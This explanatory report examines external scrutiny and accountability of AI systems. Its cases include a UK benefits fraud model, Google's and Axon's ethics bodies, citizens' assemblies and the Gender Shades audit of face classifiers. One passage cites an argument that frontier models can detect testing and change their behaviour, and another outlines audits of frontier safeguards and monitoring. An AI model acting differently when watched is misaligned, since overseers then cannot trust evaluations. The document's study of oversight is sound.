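# External scrutiny of AI systems and public deliberation as a route to accountability

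## Accountability and the ways to check an AI system

External scrutiny of an AI system means that people outside the organisation that builds or uses it examine the system or the organisation itself. They may be regulators, hired auditors, academics, journalists or campaigners, and they may work with or without the organisation's consent. The organisation's own staff do much of the checking that AI systems get. They run fairness toolkits, fill in model cards (short documents on what a model is for and how well it performs) and take hard cases to review boards. Public deliberation is a separate practice, older than AI, in which ordinary people study an issue, debate it and reach a considered judgment. One question is whether an organisation's own checks can replace outside ones. Another is whether public deliberation can hold the organisation to account where outside checks are missing or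 too weak.

### A benefits model that passed its owner's test

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait some weeks for their first payment, and many ask for an advance, which they later repay. In 2021 the department began using a machine learning model to score these requests for risk of fraud. High-scoring requests go to an official, who decides whether to pay without knowing that the model picked them out. The department's own assessment of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), reports "minimal concerns of discrimination" and concludes that it is "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running.

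The department compared how often the model flagged each group's requests and how often officials then turned the flagged requests down. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet officials rejected flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate. The model flagged people in some older age groups more often and was right about them less often. The department accepted that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. It tested age but not the other eight characteristics protected by British equality law, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional questions about them.

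The department chose the measures, did the calculations and judged the results. Who else could have found the model at fault and ensured that the finding had consequences?

### What accountability requires

The standard definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor owes an account to, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of a sanction is enough to distinguish being held to account from providing information, even if no sanction follows. Someone other than the forum can impose the consequence. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave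 parliament to put pressure on the minister. The definition is deliberately narrow. People also call an organisation "accountable" simply to praise its behaviour, and *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes that virtue from the mechanism by which somebody can call the organisation to answer.

Transparency is not enough for accountability because a published document may never reach anyone with the power to question its author. The DWP model had a long history of partial disclosure. A February 2024 internal analysis found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department's annual report gave only the conclusion, that the results raised no "immediate concerns", as the legal charity Public Law Project complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many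 questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request, which gave it facts but no right to summon anyone to answer questions. Such requests can also be refused. In a separate case in July 2024, the information regulator, ICO (2024), let the department withhold details of its anti-fraud models on the ground that release could hamper the prevention of crime.

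Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, got further. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department promised to publish its analyses of bias after the committee criticised its understanding of what its machine learning was doing. Committee members asked about the advances model again at a hearing in December 2025. The department's top official, Peter Schofield (2025), replied in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. The July assessment had reported only "measurable savings" and credited the model with helping to more than halve this type of fraud. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that these were the first public figures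 on the model's impact, and that the department would not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. By questioning the department, the committee had obtained a figure directly relevant to whether the model was proportionate.

A parliamentary committee is a political forum. Bovens also lists legal forums (courts), administrative ones (auditors and inspectors), professional ones (peers who enforce a code of practice) and social ones (interest groups, clients and the public). Courts work from the most detailed standards and can compel an answer. For example, the software company Workday must defend itself against claims that its AI hiring tools unlawfully screened out applicants (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Bovens is doubtful about social forums because public panels and interest groups often cannot pass judgment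 or impose consequences.

Capable AI models add a difficulty that Bovens did not consider. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six existing arrangements for governing AI against Bovens's conditions. A simple sentencing tool is opaque because its workings are trade secrets, and a court could fix that by ordering disclosure. Recent frontier models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and training logs does not remove that problem. The ratings are one analyst's, and Rost offers the wider pattern as a hypothesis. Still, the argument is a reason not to treat more disclosure as the remedy for every failure of oversight.

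### Who does the checking

Writers on auditing sort checkers by their tie to the organisation under examination. The clearest version turns on contracts, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) sets it out:

- First-party checking is done by the organisation itself. It runs from a developer's checklist to a full internal audit method such as SMACTR, which researchers at Google and elsewhere devised.
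- Second-party checking is done by someone under contract to the organisation, for instance a consultancy that sells audits.
- Third-party checking is done by people with no contract with the organisation, such as academics or campaign groups.

Papers use these labels differently, so a reader who sees "independent third-party audit" in a press release should ask which meaning the company intends. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) counts the non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar as a third party, but under the contractual definition that was second-party work. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a second-party auditor can be another team inside the same organisation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor hired by the organisation "external", while *AI auditing* (2024) calls such an auditor "internal".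 The contractual definition is useful because it shows who pays the auditor, but it doesn't show how good the auditor is or how much the auditor can see.

### What checkers can see

Access comes in roughly four levels, each of which supports different findings.

Public documents provide the lowest level of access. The British government has its departments publish a standard record for each algorithm they use. In its record for the advances model, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lists claim data as the input and a probability of fraud as the output, but withholds the system's architecture. Trendall counted 17 fields with redactions. People can appeal if they are refused a document under freedom of information law, but they have no such way to challenge a redaction in these records.

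With black-box access, a checker can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. This is enough to run a controlled comparison, such as submitting two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and seeing whether the scores differ. The method works well for products that anyone can buy or query, but poorly for a model that assesses benefits claims, because an outsider could only test it by filing a false claim.

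A checker with access to the model's internals can read the code and the weights, see which variables the model uses, and calculate error rates on real cases instead of invented ones. A checker with access to the organisation can also talk to staff, attend meetings and read internal documents, and so learn things that no test of the software can show, such as whether anyone warned the managers and what the managers did about it. Embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer, aims for this kind of access.

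*AI auditing* observes that third-party auditors, who have no formal tie to their target, typically struggle to get the information they need. But when Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, they found that every one had some mechanism for giving auditors access to otherwise confidential information.

Access is of little use, though, if the records do not exist. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish transparency, the availability of information about a system, from auditability, which is whether the system can be evaluated systematically and independently and depends on documentation, logs and traceable data. Even an auditor with full access to the department could not reliably test whether the advances model treats ethnic groups differently, because too few of the flagged claimants had stated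 their ethnicity. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

### Meeting a standard and choosing one

An audit compares a system with a stated standard and ends in a finding. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) calls for a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that people who rely on the audit can act on it. Someone must choose the standard before the audit, and even full access to the model cannot determine which standard to choose.

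Whether the DWP model treats nationalities fairly depends on the standard used. It fails the familiar standard that a model should flag all groups at the same rate, because it flags non-UK nationals more often. It passes the standard that flags should be right equally often for every group, at least if "right" means that an official agreed with the flag, which is all the department measured. The department used neither standard. It acknowledged that equality analysis usually looks for equal rates, but argued that fraud is not spread evenly across claims. It defined a "good" outcome as one in which the groups flagged more often are also those whose flags prove correct more often. By that rule, the nationality result is an inconsistency that calls for retraining, while the result for claimants under 35 counts as good, because the model flags their claims more often and officials reject them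 more often.

The department must also decide how large a gap matters. It divides each group's rate by the rate for the largest group and calls the ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25. A group that the model flags 20 per cent more often than the largest group has a ratio of 1.20, so its gap is not counted as notable.

A statistician could defend each rule. Choosing between them means deciding how to weigh the money saved against the trouble caused to honest claimants, for whom a flag typically meant a day's delay, and whether it matters that the delay falls more often on foreigners. An auditor has no special authority to decide these questions. Legislators or judges may settle them. If they do not, the organisation that runs the model does so by default, unless someone puts the questions to the public.

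### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a small group of people, chosen to resemble a population, who meet to deliberate on a public question. The best-known kinds are citizens' juries, which have perhaps a dozen to two dozen members, and citizens' assemblies, which often have between 50 and 150.

1. The organisers agree a question with the body that will receive the answer, and send invitations to a large random sample of people or households, often several thousand. Most do not reply.
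2. From those who volunteer, the organisers draw the members by lottery. This is sortition. They adjust the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and region. The adjustment corrects only for the traits that the organisers count: if people who distrust the government throw the letter away, the lottery cannot bring them back. Organisers usually pay members for their time, so that people on low incomes can afford to come.
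3. Members receive a briefing on the issue. Whoever writes it can tilt the result, so careful organisers have people from opposing camps review the material first.
4. Experts and advocates give evidence and the members question them. In some processes the members can also call witnesses of their own.
5. Members talk the matter over at small tables, each with a facilitator who keeps the confident from taking over and draws out the quiet. The facilitator is not supposed to have a view.
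6. The tables draft recommendations, which the whole group compares, merges and amends.
7. Members vote. Many assemblies require more than a bare majority, and some print the dissenting views beside the result.
8. The group delivers its report to the decision maker, who may have promised a public reply by a certain date, or may have promised nothing.

A deliberative poll is similar but involves no drafting. Members answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussions, and the result is the change in their opinions.

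A citizens' assembly of 100 people is better placed to say what a fair fraud-detection model would look like than to find a bug in one, and some theorists would give such groups power over AI development itself. Bovens, however, classes consultation and participation as inputs made before a decision, which lack "the element of justification, judgement and consequences" that his definition of accountability requires. An assembly that advises a company on its future rules has therefore not held the company to account. For that, the company would have to explain to the assembly what it did with the advice, and face possible consequences if its explanation was poor. This makes the last of the eight steps more important for accountability than the first seven.

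### Five questions for every case

Raji and colleagues break audit systems down into five features of design: what the auditors examine, how independent they are, what access and protection they get, what professional standards bind them, and what must happen afterwards. Five similar questions work for any of the routes described above, a citizens' assembly included:

1. What could the checkers see?
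2. Who chose them, and who paid them?
3. Who set the standard?
4. What did they or the organisation publish?
5. What followed from a bad finding, or would have followed?

The first case is the advances model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a public body that protects the rights of European citizens who live in Britain under the Brexit agreements, looked into reports that the model put some nationalities at a disadvantage. It closed the matter in August 2026 with IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The department neither chose nor paid the IMA to do this work, but it did decide what to share, which included classified information and an onsite visit. The IMA's standard came from the Brexit agreements, but its main reported assurance is only that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. A model can still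 flag foreigners more often if it uses other facts about a claim that tend to go with nationality, and the department's own figures show that this model did flag them more often. The IMA had discussed those figures with the department and was satisfied that European citizens faced no greater risk of disadvantage. It could not publish the classified evidence, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. The IMA made no adverse finding and took no further action.

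Two months later Ben Spencer, a Conservative member of parliament, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It contained no rates for any group. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department was testing another AI model, one that would help staff choose which Universal Credit claims to review.

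## Internal ethics tools and review at Google and Axon

The Department for Work and Pensions checked its benefits model against a standard it had written itself. Some technology companies have gone well beyond that, with published audit methods, full-time ethics research teams, and boards of outside advisers. Two well-documented cases are Google and Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras.

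### Model cards, toolkits and checklists

A model card records a model's purpose, how the developers built it, what they assumed, and how well it works overall and for different groups of people. The aim is to keep anyone from using the model for a job it doesn't suit. A datasheet does the same for a dataset, recording who collected the data and how, whether the data concern people, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the collection. Margaret Mitchell was lead author of the paper that proposed model cards, and Timnit Gebru was lead author of the paper that proposed datasheets. They jointly led Google's ethical AI team.

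A fairness toolkit is software that compares a model's results across groups. Examples include Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool. The developer still has to choose the measure. For a model that decides on loans, "disparate impact" compares how often each group gets a loan. "Equal opportunity" makes the same comparison, but only among people who would repay.

Checklists came to AI from fields such as aircraft design. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) advise asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk instead of asking yes/no questions, which people can answer without thinking.

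Most of the available tools for auditing AI help with measurement. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI and counted the tools. They found 376 for evaluation and 61 for what they call accountability, which includes discovering harms and pressing for change. Only two of the 61 help auditors communicate their results.

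### How a SMACTR audit works

Raji and colleagues propose SMACTR, a method that combines these tools into a full internal audit. The letters stand for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A dedicated team of employees carries out the audit before the product's launch. Eight of the nine authors, including Mitchell and Gebru, worked at Google. Raji was at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has Google as a partner.

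The paper's worked example features a fictional consultancy, Company X, which has adopted five AI principles, including fairness and privacy. A client wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in its photo booths.

1. **Scoping.** The product team hands over its requirements and confirms the principles that apply. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers who could suffer harm and how badly. For a photo booth, the worst they foresee is an excluded or dissatisfied customer.
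2. **Mapping.** The auditors list everyone involved, chart how the system fits together and interview the engineers. They also begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineer's list of the ways a design could fail and what each failure would do. The booth would tend to fail people with autism, and people from cultures where one doesn't smile for a formal photograph.
3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors check that the expected documents exist, and can make the product team write any that are missing. The datasheet reveals that about 78 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The model card identifies a possible misuse, which is to treat a smile as proof of happiness.
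4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the model fail, using inputs based on their list of likely failures. They then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. The detector works less well for some under-represented groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk, and its use of face data puts privacy at risk.
5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles and agree a plan with the engineers. They might retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and explain how the booth stores photographs. Company X could then approve the product. A "design history file", an idea borrowed from medical devices, keeps the records from which someone could later reconstruct the decisions.

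A second hypothetical client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could result in a child's death, so the audit might end with the project being cancelled.

Because both clients are fictional, the paper shows how an audit would run but offers no evidence that audited products turn out better. It also leaves several decisions to the company. Products are audited against the company's own principles, which the authors accept because there is no universal set. They ask how close the results for different groups must be, and suggest that the field might one day set a threshold. They don't cover how a company should decide which products to audit. The auditors report mainly to colleagues, and the company's leaders use the findings to help decide whether to launch.

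### How practitioners use the tools

Early research found that developers struggled with fairness toolkits. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises several of these studies. One interviewed 20 machine learning practitioners and concluded that the toolkits needed to support more kinds of model. Another followed 11 practitioners and found that beginners had trouble using the toolkits and wanted better teaching material in them.

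Adoption has since grown. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI commercially. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of the toolkits that researchers showed them. Since 2023, studies have found developers using the toolkits in daily work, and some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

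More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that practitioners lacked the expertise for the work, and more than 120 reported that their companies gave it lower priority than other AI development. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In a 2022 study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which often fails because other facts about a person can reveal their sex. Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were becoming box-ticking exercises.

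*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (December 2025), a smaller study, reports similar findings from interviews with 26 practitioners. Sixteen said fairness was left out of decisions, six described it as negotiable, and four described it as a core value. Eight had no formal fairness metrics or made only ad hoc checks.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from practitioners describing their own work. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the research can't establish whether the tools made any system fairer. The review's account of misuse is more credible because five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, which has its own toolkit to promote.

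### Google's council, its researchers and its principles

Google published its AI principles in June 2018. They listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and, as DatacenterDynamics recounts, surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms".

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise on hard cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would meet four times that year and that Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed an open letter calling for her removal over views they described as anti-trans and anti-immigrant,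 according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, Google ended the council, saying that it "can't function as we wanted".

The next dispute concerned Google's own staff. In 2020 Gebru, four Google colleagues and some outsiders wrote a paper about the ethics of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google told her to withdraw it, and she left the company in early December. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints an email from her and one from Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division.

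By Dean's account, the internal reviewers got the paper a day before its deadline, although the rules required two weeks, and the authors submitted it without waiting for comments. The reviewers then judged that the paper ignored recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru demanded the names of everyone consulted and their exact comments, and wrote that she would otherwise leave. Google accepted this as a resignation.

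According to Gebru, she told the company's publicity and policy staff about the paper before she wrote it, and for two months they only asked her for updates. Then a senior manager called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the following week. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document but would not say who wrote them. Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired* quotes a post in which she wrote, "I hadn't resigned". She said Google dismissed her over an email to a staff group for women and their allies, in which she accused the company of silencing marginalised people. Fortune (2020) reported that members of her team rejected Dean's claim that the paper fell below the company's standards.

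The two accounts conflict on how Gebru left Google and on the quality of the paper. But they agree that Google's managers decided whether research critical of a technology the company used could be published, and that Gebru could not find out who had objected to the paper. Her email, which was mostly about the treatment of women and Black employees, urged colleagues to consider "what types of pressures can also be applied from the outside".

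Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. The company told Axios that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell had said that Google locked her out of its network after she used software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported that her union was "concerned" that the lockout was retaliation. In the same week, Google put its AI ethics teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, and Dean acknowledged that the company should have handled Gebru's case "with more sensitivity". Within three months, Gebru and Mitchell had both lost jobs in which they might have put into practice the SMACTR paper they co-wrote.

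On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of forbidden applications from its AI principles. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which compared the two versions. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI development, Fortune (2025) reported. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter that the revised commitments were vague. The change affects any audit that uses a company's principles as its standard. In January 2025, a proposal for an AI weapon would have failed such an audit at the scoping stage. A month later, the auditors would have had only general terms to interpret, with no rule against weapons as such.

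### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018 to advise it on new policing technology. The board consisted of about a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff. The board had influence for some years. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members credit it with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media.

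In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. The board studied the idea for more than a year, and nine former members describe the process in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023). With Axon's agreement, the board considered only the use it found most persuasive, which was a drone used instead of a gun when an officer can't safely approach an armed person. It designed a trial with the strictest safeguards it could devise. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before each use, legislators would have to authorise the programme, and independent auditors would test any aiming software for racial bias.

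In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even this trial. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a small test, given that American police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the past year. The majority doubted the safeguards would work in practice. Police forces often fail to enforce their own rules, courts often shield officers from liability, and officers fired for misconduct can find work at another force.

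On 24 May a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was "officially beginning development of a remotely operated, non-lethal drone system" (Fortune, 2022). The drones would be housed in school ceilings, and operators would guide them using surveillance cameras. Axon told its ethics board shortly before the announcement, and members pleaded with the company to hold back. They had never evaluated drones in schools, and for years they had warned Axon against constant live surveillance.

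Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project the same day. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reports that Smith said he had meant to "initiate a conversation" and called it "unfortunate" that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. The board disbanded soon afterwards. Smith kept pursuing the idea, and by January 2023 he was reporting talks with teachers and policymakers, which the former members saw as an attempt to win acceptance for armed drones. The Markup (2023) reported that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

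### Why internal review cannot replace outside evaluation

Internal reviewers depend on the organisation they review. Raji and colleagues accept that their auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit". The practitioners who picked flattering metrics fit the expectation that this shared interest softens findings, but Gebru and the Axon board both delivered criticism that their companies didn't want. In those two cases, the conflict of interest affected what managers did with the criticism. The conflict is therefore a better reason to ask what happened to unwelcome findings than to distrust every internal finding.

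A related worry is that people who build and check a product together share the same blind spots. Axon's school drone is an example. Members of the company's own board pointed out that mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and that it was unclear how a drone would reach the right part of a building. Axon later suggested cutting holes in all the doors. The board members came from law, computer science and community groups, so a company can reduce its blind spots by bringing in people with other backgrounds, without handing the whole evaluation to another organisation.

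Control over the scope is harder to fix. CDT (2025), a digital rights group, ranks assessments from open exploration of possible harms to tests of one specific question, and notes that broad assessments can reveal unforeseen problems. Axon's board itself chose to examine the police trial, and management did not force a narrow question on it, but the company announced a different product. SMACTR has the same weakness, because it begins only after someone has decided that a product needs an audit. An outside consultancy working under contract can also have its scope restricted. Only an evaluator who chooses the target, or has a legal duty to examine it, avoids this problem.

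Secrecy limits what the public can learn even from a careful review. The board members who co-wrote the Axon report had all signed non-disclosure agreements covering future products. They could describe the drone because Axon had already made it public, but they left out everything Axon had not disclosed. Axon had agreed to a public report on the board's decision, whereas Gebru got no such report from the anonymous reviewers of her paper. But the public report was a concession by the company. If Axon had developed the school drone quietly, the non-disclosure agreements would have barred members from warning the schools.

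The most serious weakness of such bodies is that, in Bovens's terms, they can question and judge but can't by themselves make the organisation face consequences. The Axon board's vote was only advisory, and members knew that the company had rejected their advice before. The pause followed a public resignation, a sanction that a board member can use only once. Google was able to end its council with a note at the top of a blog post. Deng and colleagues found that fear of regulation was among practitioners' strongest arguments for getting money and staff for ethics work. That suggests internal review works best when somebody outside the company can punish it for ignoring the review.

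Better staff and wider membership can reduce the first two problems. The other three arise because the company still decides what to examine, what to publish and whether to act. Improving the tools does not remove these problems, so internal review cannot replace an evaluator with independent authority.

### What internal review does better

Insiders still have advantages few outsiders can match. Raji and colleagues point out that outsiders usually have only black-box access, because companies guard training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. Outsiders also tend to arrive after launch, when the system may already have harmed people. Axon's decision to leave out facial recognition is the best example of insiders' early influence, because no outsider could have tested a product that Axon had not built. The resigning members valued their "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers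 were planning and said it had helped them inform legislators.

Secrecy has a legitimate purpose too. Someone who steals the weights of a powerful model can run it without the developer's safeguards, and every extra person with access adds to that risk. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) account for this in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a plan for the companies that build the most capable models. They propose copying an arrangement common in banks and listed companies, in which a chief audit executive reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers being audited.

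The auditors could work at three levels. They could test the model itself, for instance by checking whether its safeguards block dangerous requests. They could check the systems around it, including who can access the weights and whether monitoring would detect misuse. Or they could examine governance, including whether a safety committee can stop a release. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence but go out of date fastest, because people find new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits cost less and stay valid for longer. When Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested models, and there was little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

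They see advantages in a mixed team, led by an employee, with outside specialists joining for particular jobs. The most sensitive material could then stay with a few insiders, while the specialists would add expertise and credibility. More frequent audits would keep the findings current but slow the development and safety teams.

The plan would give internal review some of the power that Axon's ethics board lacked, because directors can delay a product or dismiss an executive. It also fits a European code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that they are managing the gravest risks properly. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence would be hard to preserve in companies that their founders still run. Axon, whose founder is chief executive, illustrates this difficulty. Managers would answer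 to the directors, who could hold them to account for a bad audit without telling customers or the public that it had taken place.

But internal audits can make outside scrutiny easier. Raji and colleagues intend their model cards, test results and design histories partly for third parties to examine later.

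## Outside tests without permission: the Gender Shades study of face analysis

Before Timnit Gebru joined Google, she helped test commercial software without needing the cooperation of the companies that made it. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had found that face-analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. To measure the problem, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial gender classifiers, programs that label a photographed face male or female, in *Gender Shades*. Errors are easy to count because there are only two possible answers, and random guessing would be right about half the time.

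No company commissioned the test. The researchers chose the products, set the standard and published the results with the companies' names. Gebru did the work as a student at Stanford, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, but by the time the paper came out she worked at Microsoft, one of the companies tested.

### How the researchers built the test

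The image sets that developers already used were unsuitable for the purpose. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two of them and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A, a United States government set, and 86.2 per cent of the other. Only 4.4 per cent of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

They therefore assembled their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had high proportions of women, and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The portraits were also free to use.

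Three people, including the two authors, labelled each face by sex and skin type. They judged sex from the politician's name, title and appearance. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which helps doctors assess the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker", partly because a photograph can't reliably separate neighbouring types. They acknowledged that the scale is coarse for dark skin and that two sex labels leave out many transgender people. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the finished set.

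In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They included a Chinese product because earlier research had found that face recognition systems tend to work better on people from the region where the systems were developed. The researchers had only black-box access, and the companies' documentation didn't describe the training data or report accuracy on existing tests of gender classification.

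### What the average concealed

The table gives the percentage of faces that each service labelled wrongly.

| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

IBM's service was right 87.9 per cent of the time overall, but it mislabelled more than one in three darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for 61 per cent of the errors. The problem would have been even harder to see with IJB-A, an older image set that contains few darker-skinned women. If IBM's error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall accuracy on a set with IJB-A's mix of people would have been about 95 per cent. MIT News reports that two of the services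 had error rates of 46.5 and 46.8 per cent for women with the darkest skin type, close to the rate expected from guessing.

Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image quality could not fully account for the gap, although the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were of good quality and covered a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women. The researchers did not claim that skin colour alone was the cause, because darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

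### The 2018 retest

The researchers sent the three companies a draft in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the results with the names included about seven weeks later. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test to see what had changed. On 21 August 2018 they ran the same portraits through the three original services and two others, Amazon's Rekognition and a product from Kairos, a small company. The next table again shows the percentage of faces labelled wrongly.

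| Service | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7 | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6 | not tested | 22.5 |

All three original companies had released new versions, IBM in 66 days and Microsoft and Megvii in just over six months. Every service still made the most errors on darker-skinned women, and IBM's new version misclassified about one in six of them. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

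### Did publicity cause the improvement?

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that being publicly named led the original three companies to improve. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates for darker-skinned women much like those of the original three before being named. But nobody had run the portraits through Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so either company might have started with higher error rates and improved as much as IBM did without being named.

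The researchers also did not choose at random which companies to name first. They added Amazon to the retest because police forces were using Rekognition, and Kairos because its chief executive had already responded publicly to Gender Shades, so Kairos had also been exposed to some of the publicity. Amazon says it made significant improvements to Rekognition in November 2018, two months before it was named in the retest. By then the ACLU, a civil liberties group, had published its own critical test of Rekognition.

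Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company's new model had taken eight or nine months and "isn't specifically a response to her paper". That would mean the work began in mid-2017, well before the draft arrived. But he also said that IBM had addressed Buolamwini's questions directly, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions.

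The retest is good evidence that companies could shrink the gap within months once they chose to, but weaker evidence that publicity made them choose to. A stronger study would have tested all five companies at the start and randomly chosen which to name.

### Amazon's objections and the reply

Amazon responded within a day of the press coverage. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at the company's cloud division, called the research "misleading". His main complaint was that it tested gender classification, a form of facial analysis, which describes a face, rather than facial recognition, which police use to look for a match between faces. He wrote that Amazon had built facial analysis and facial recognition on different technology and data.

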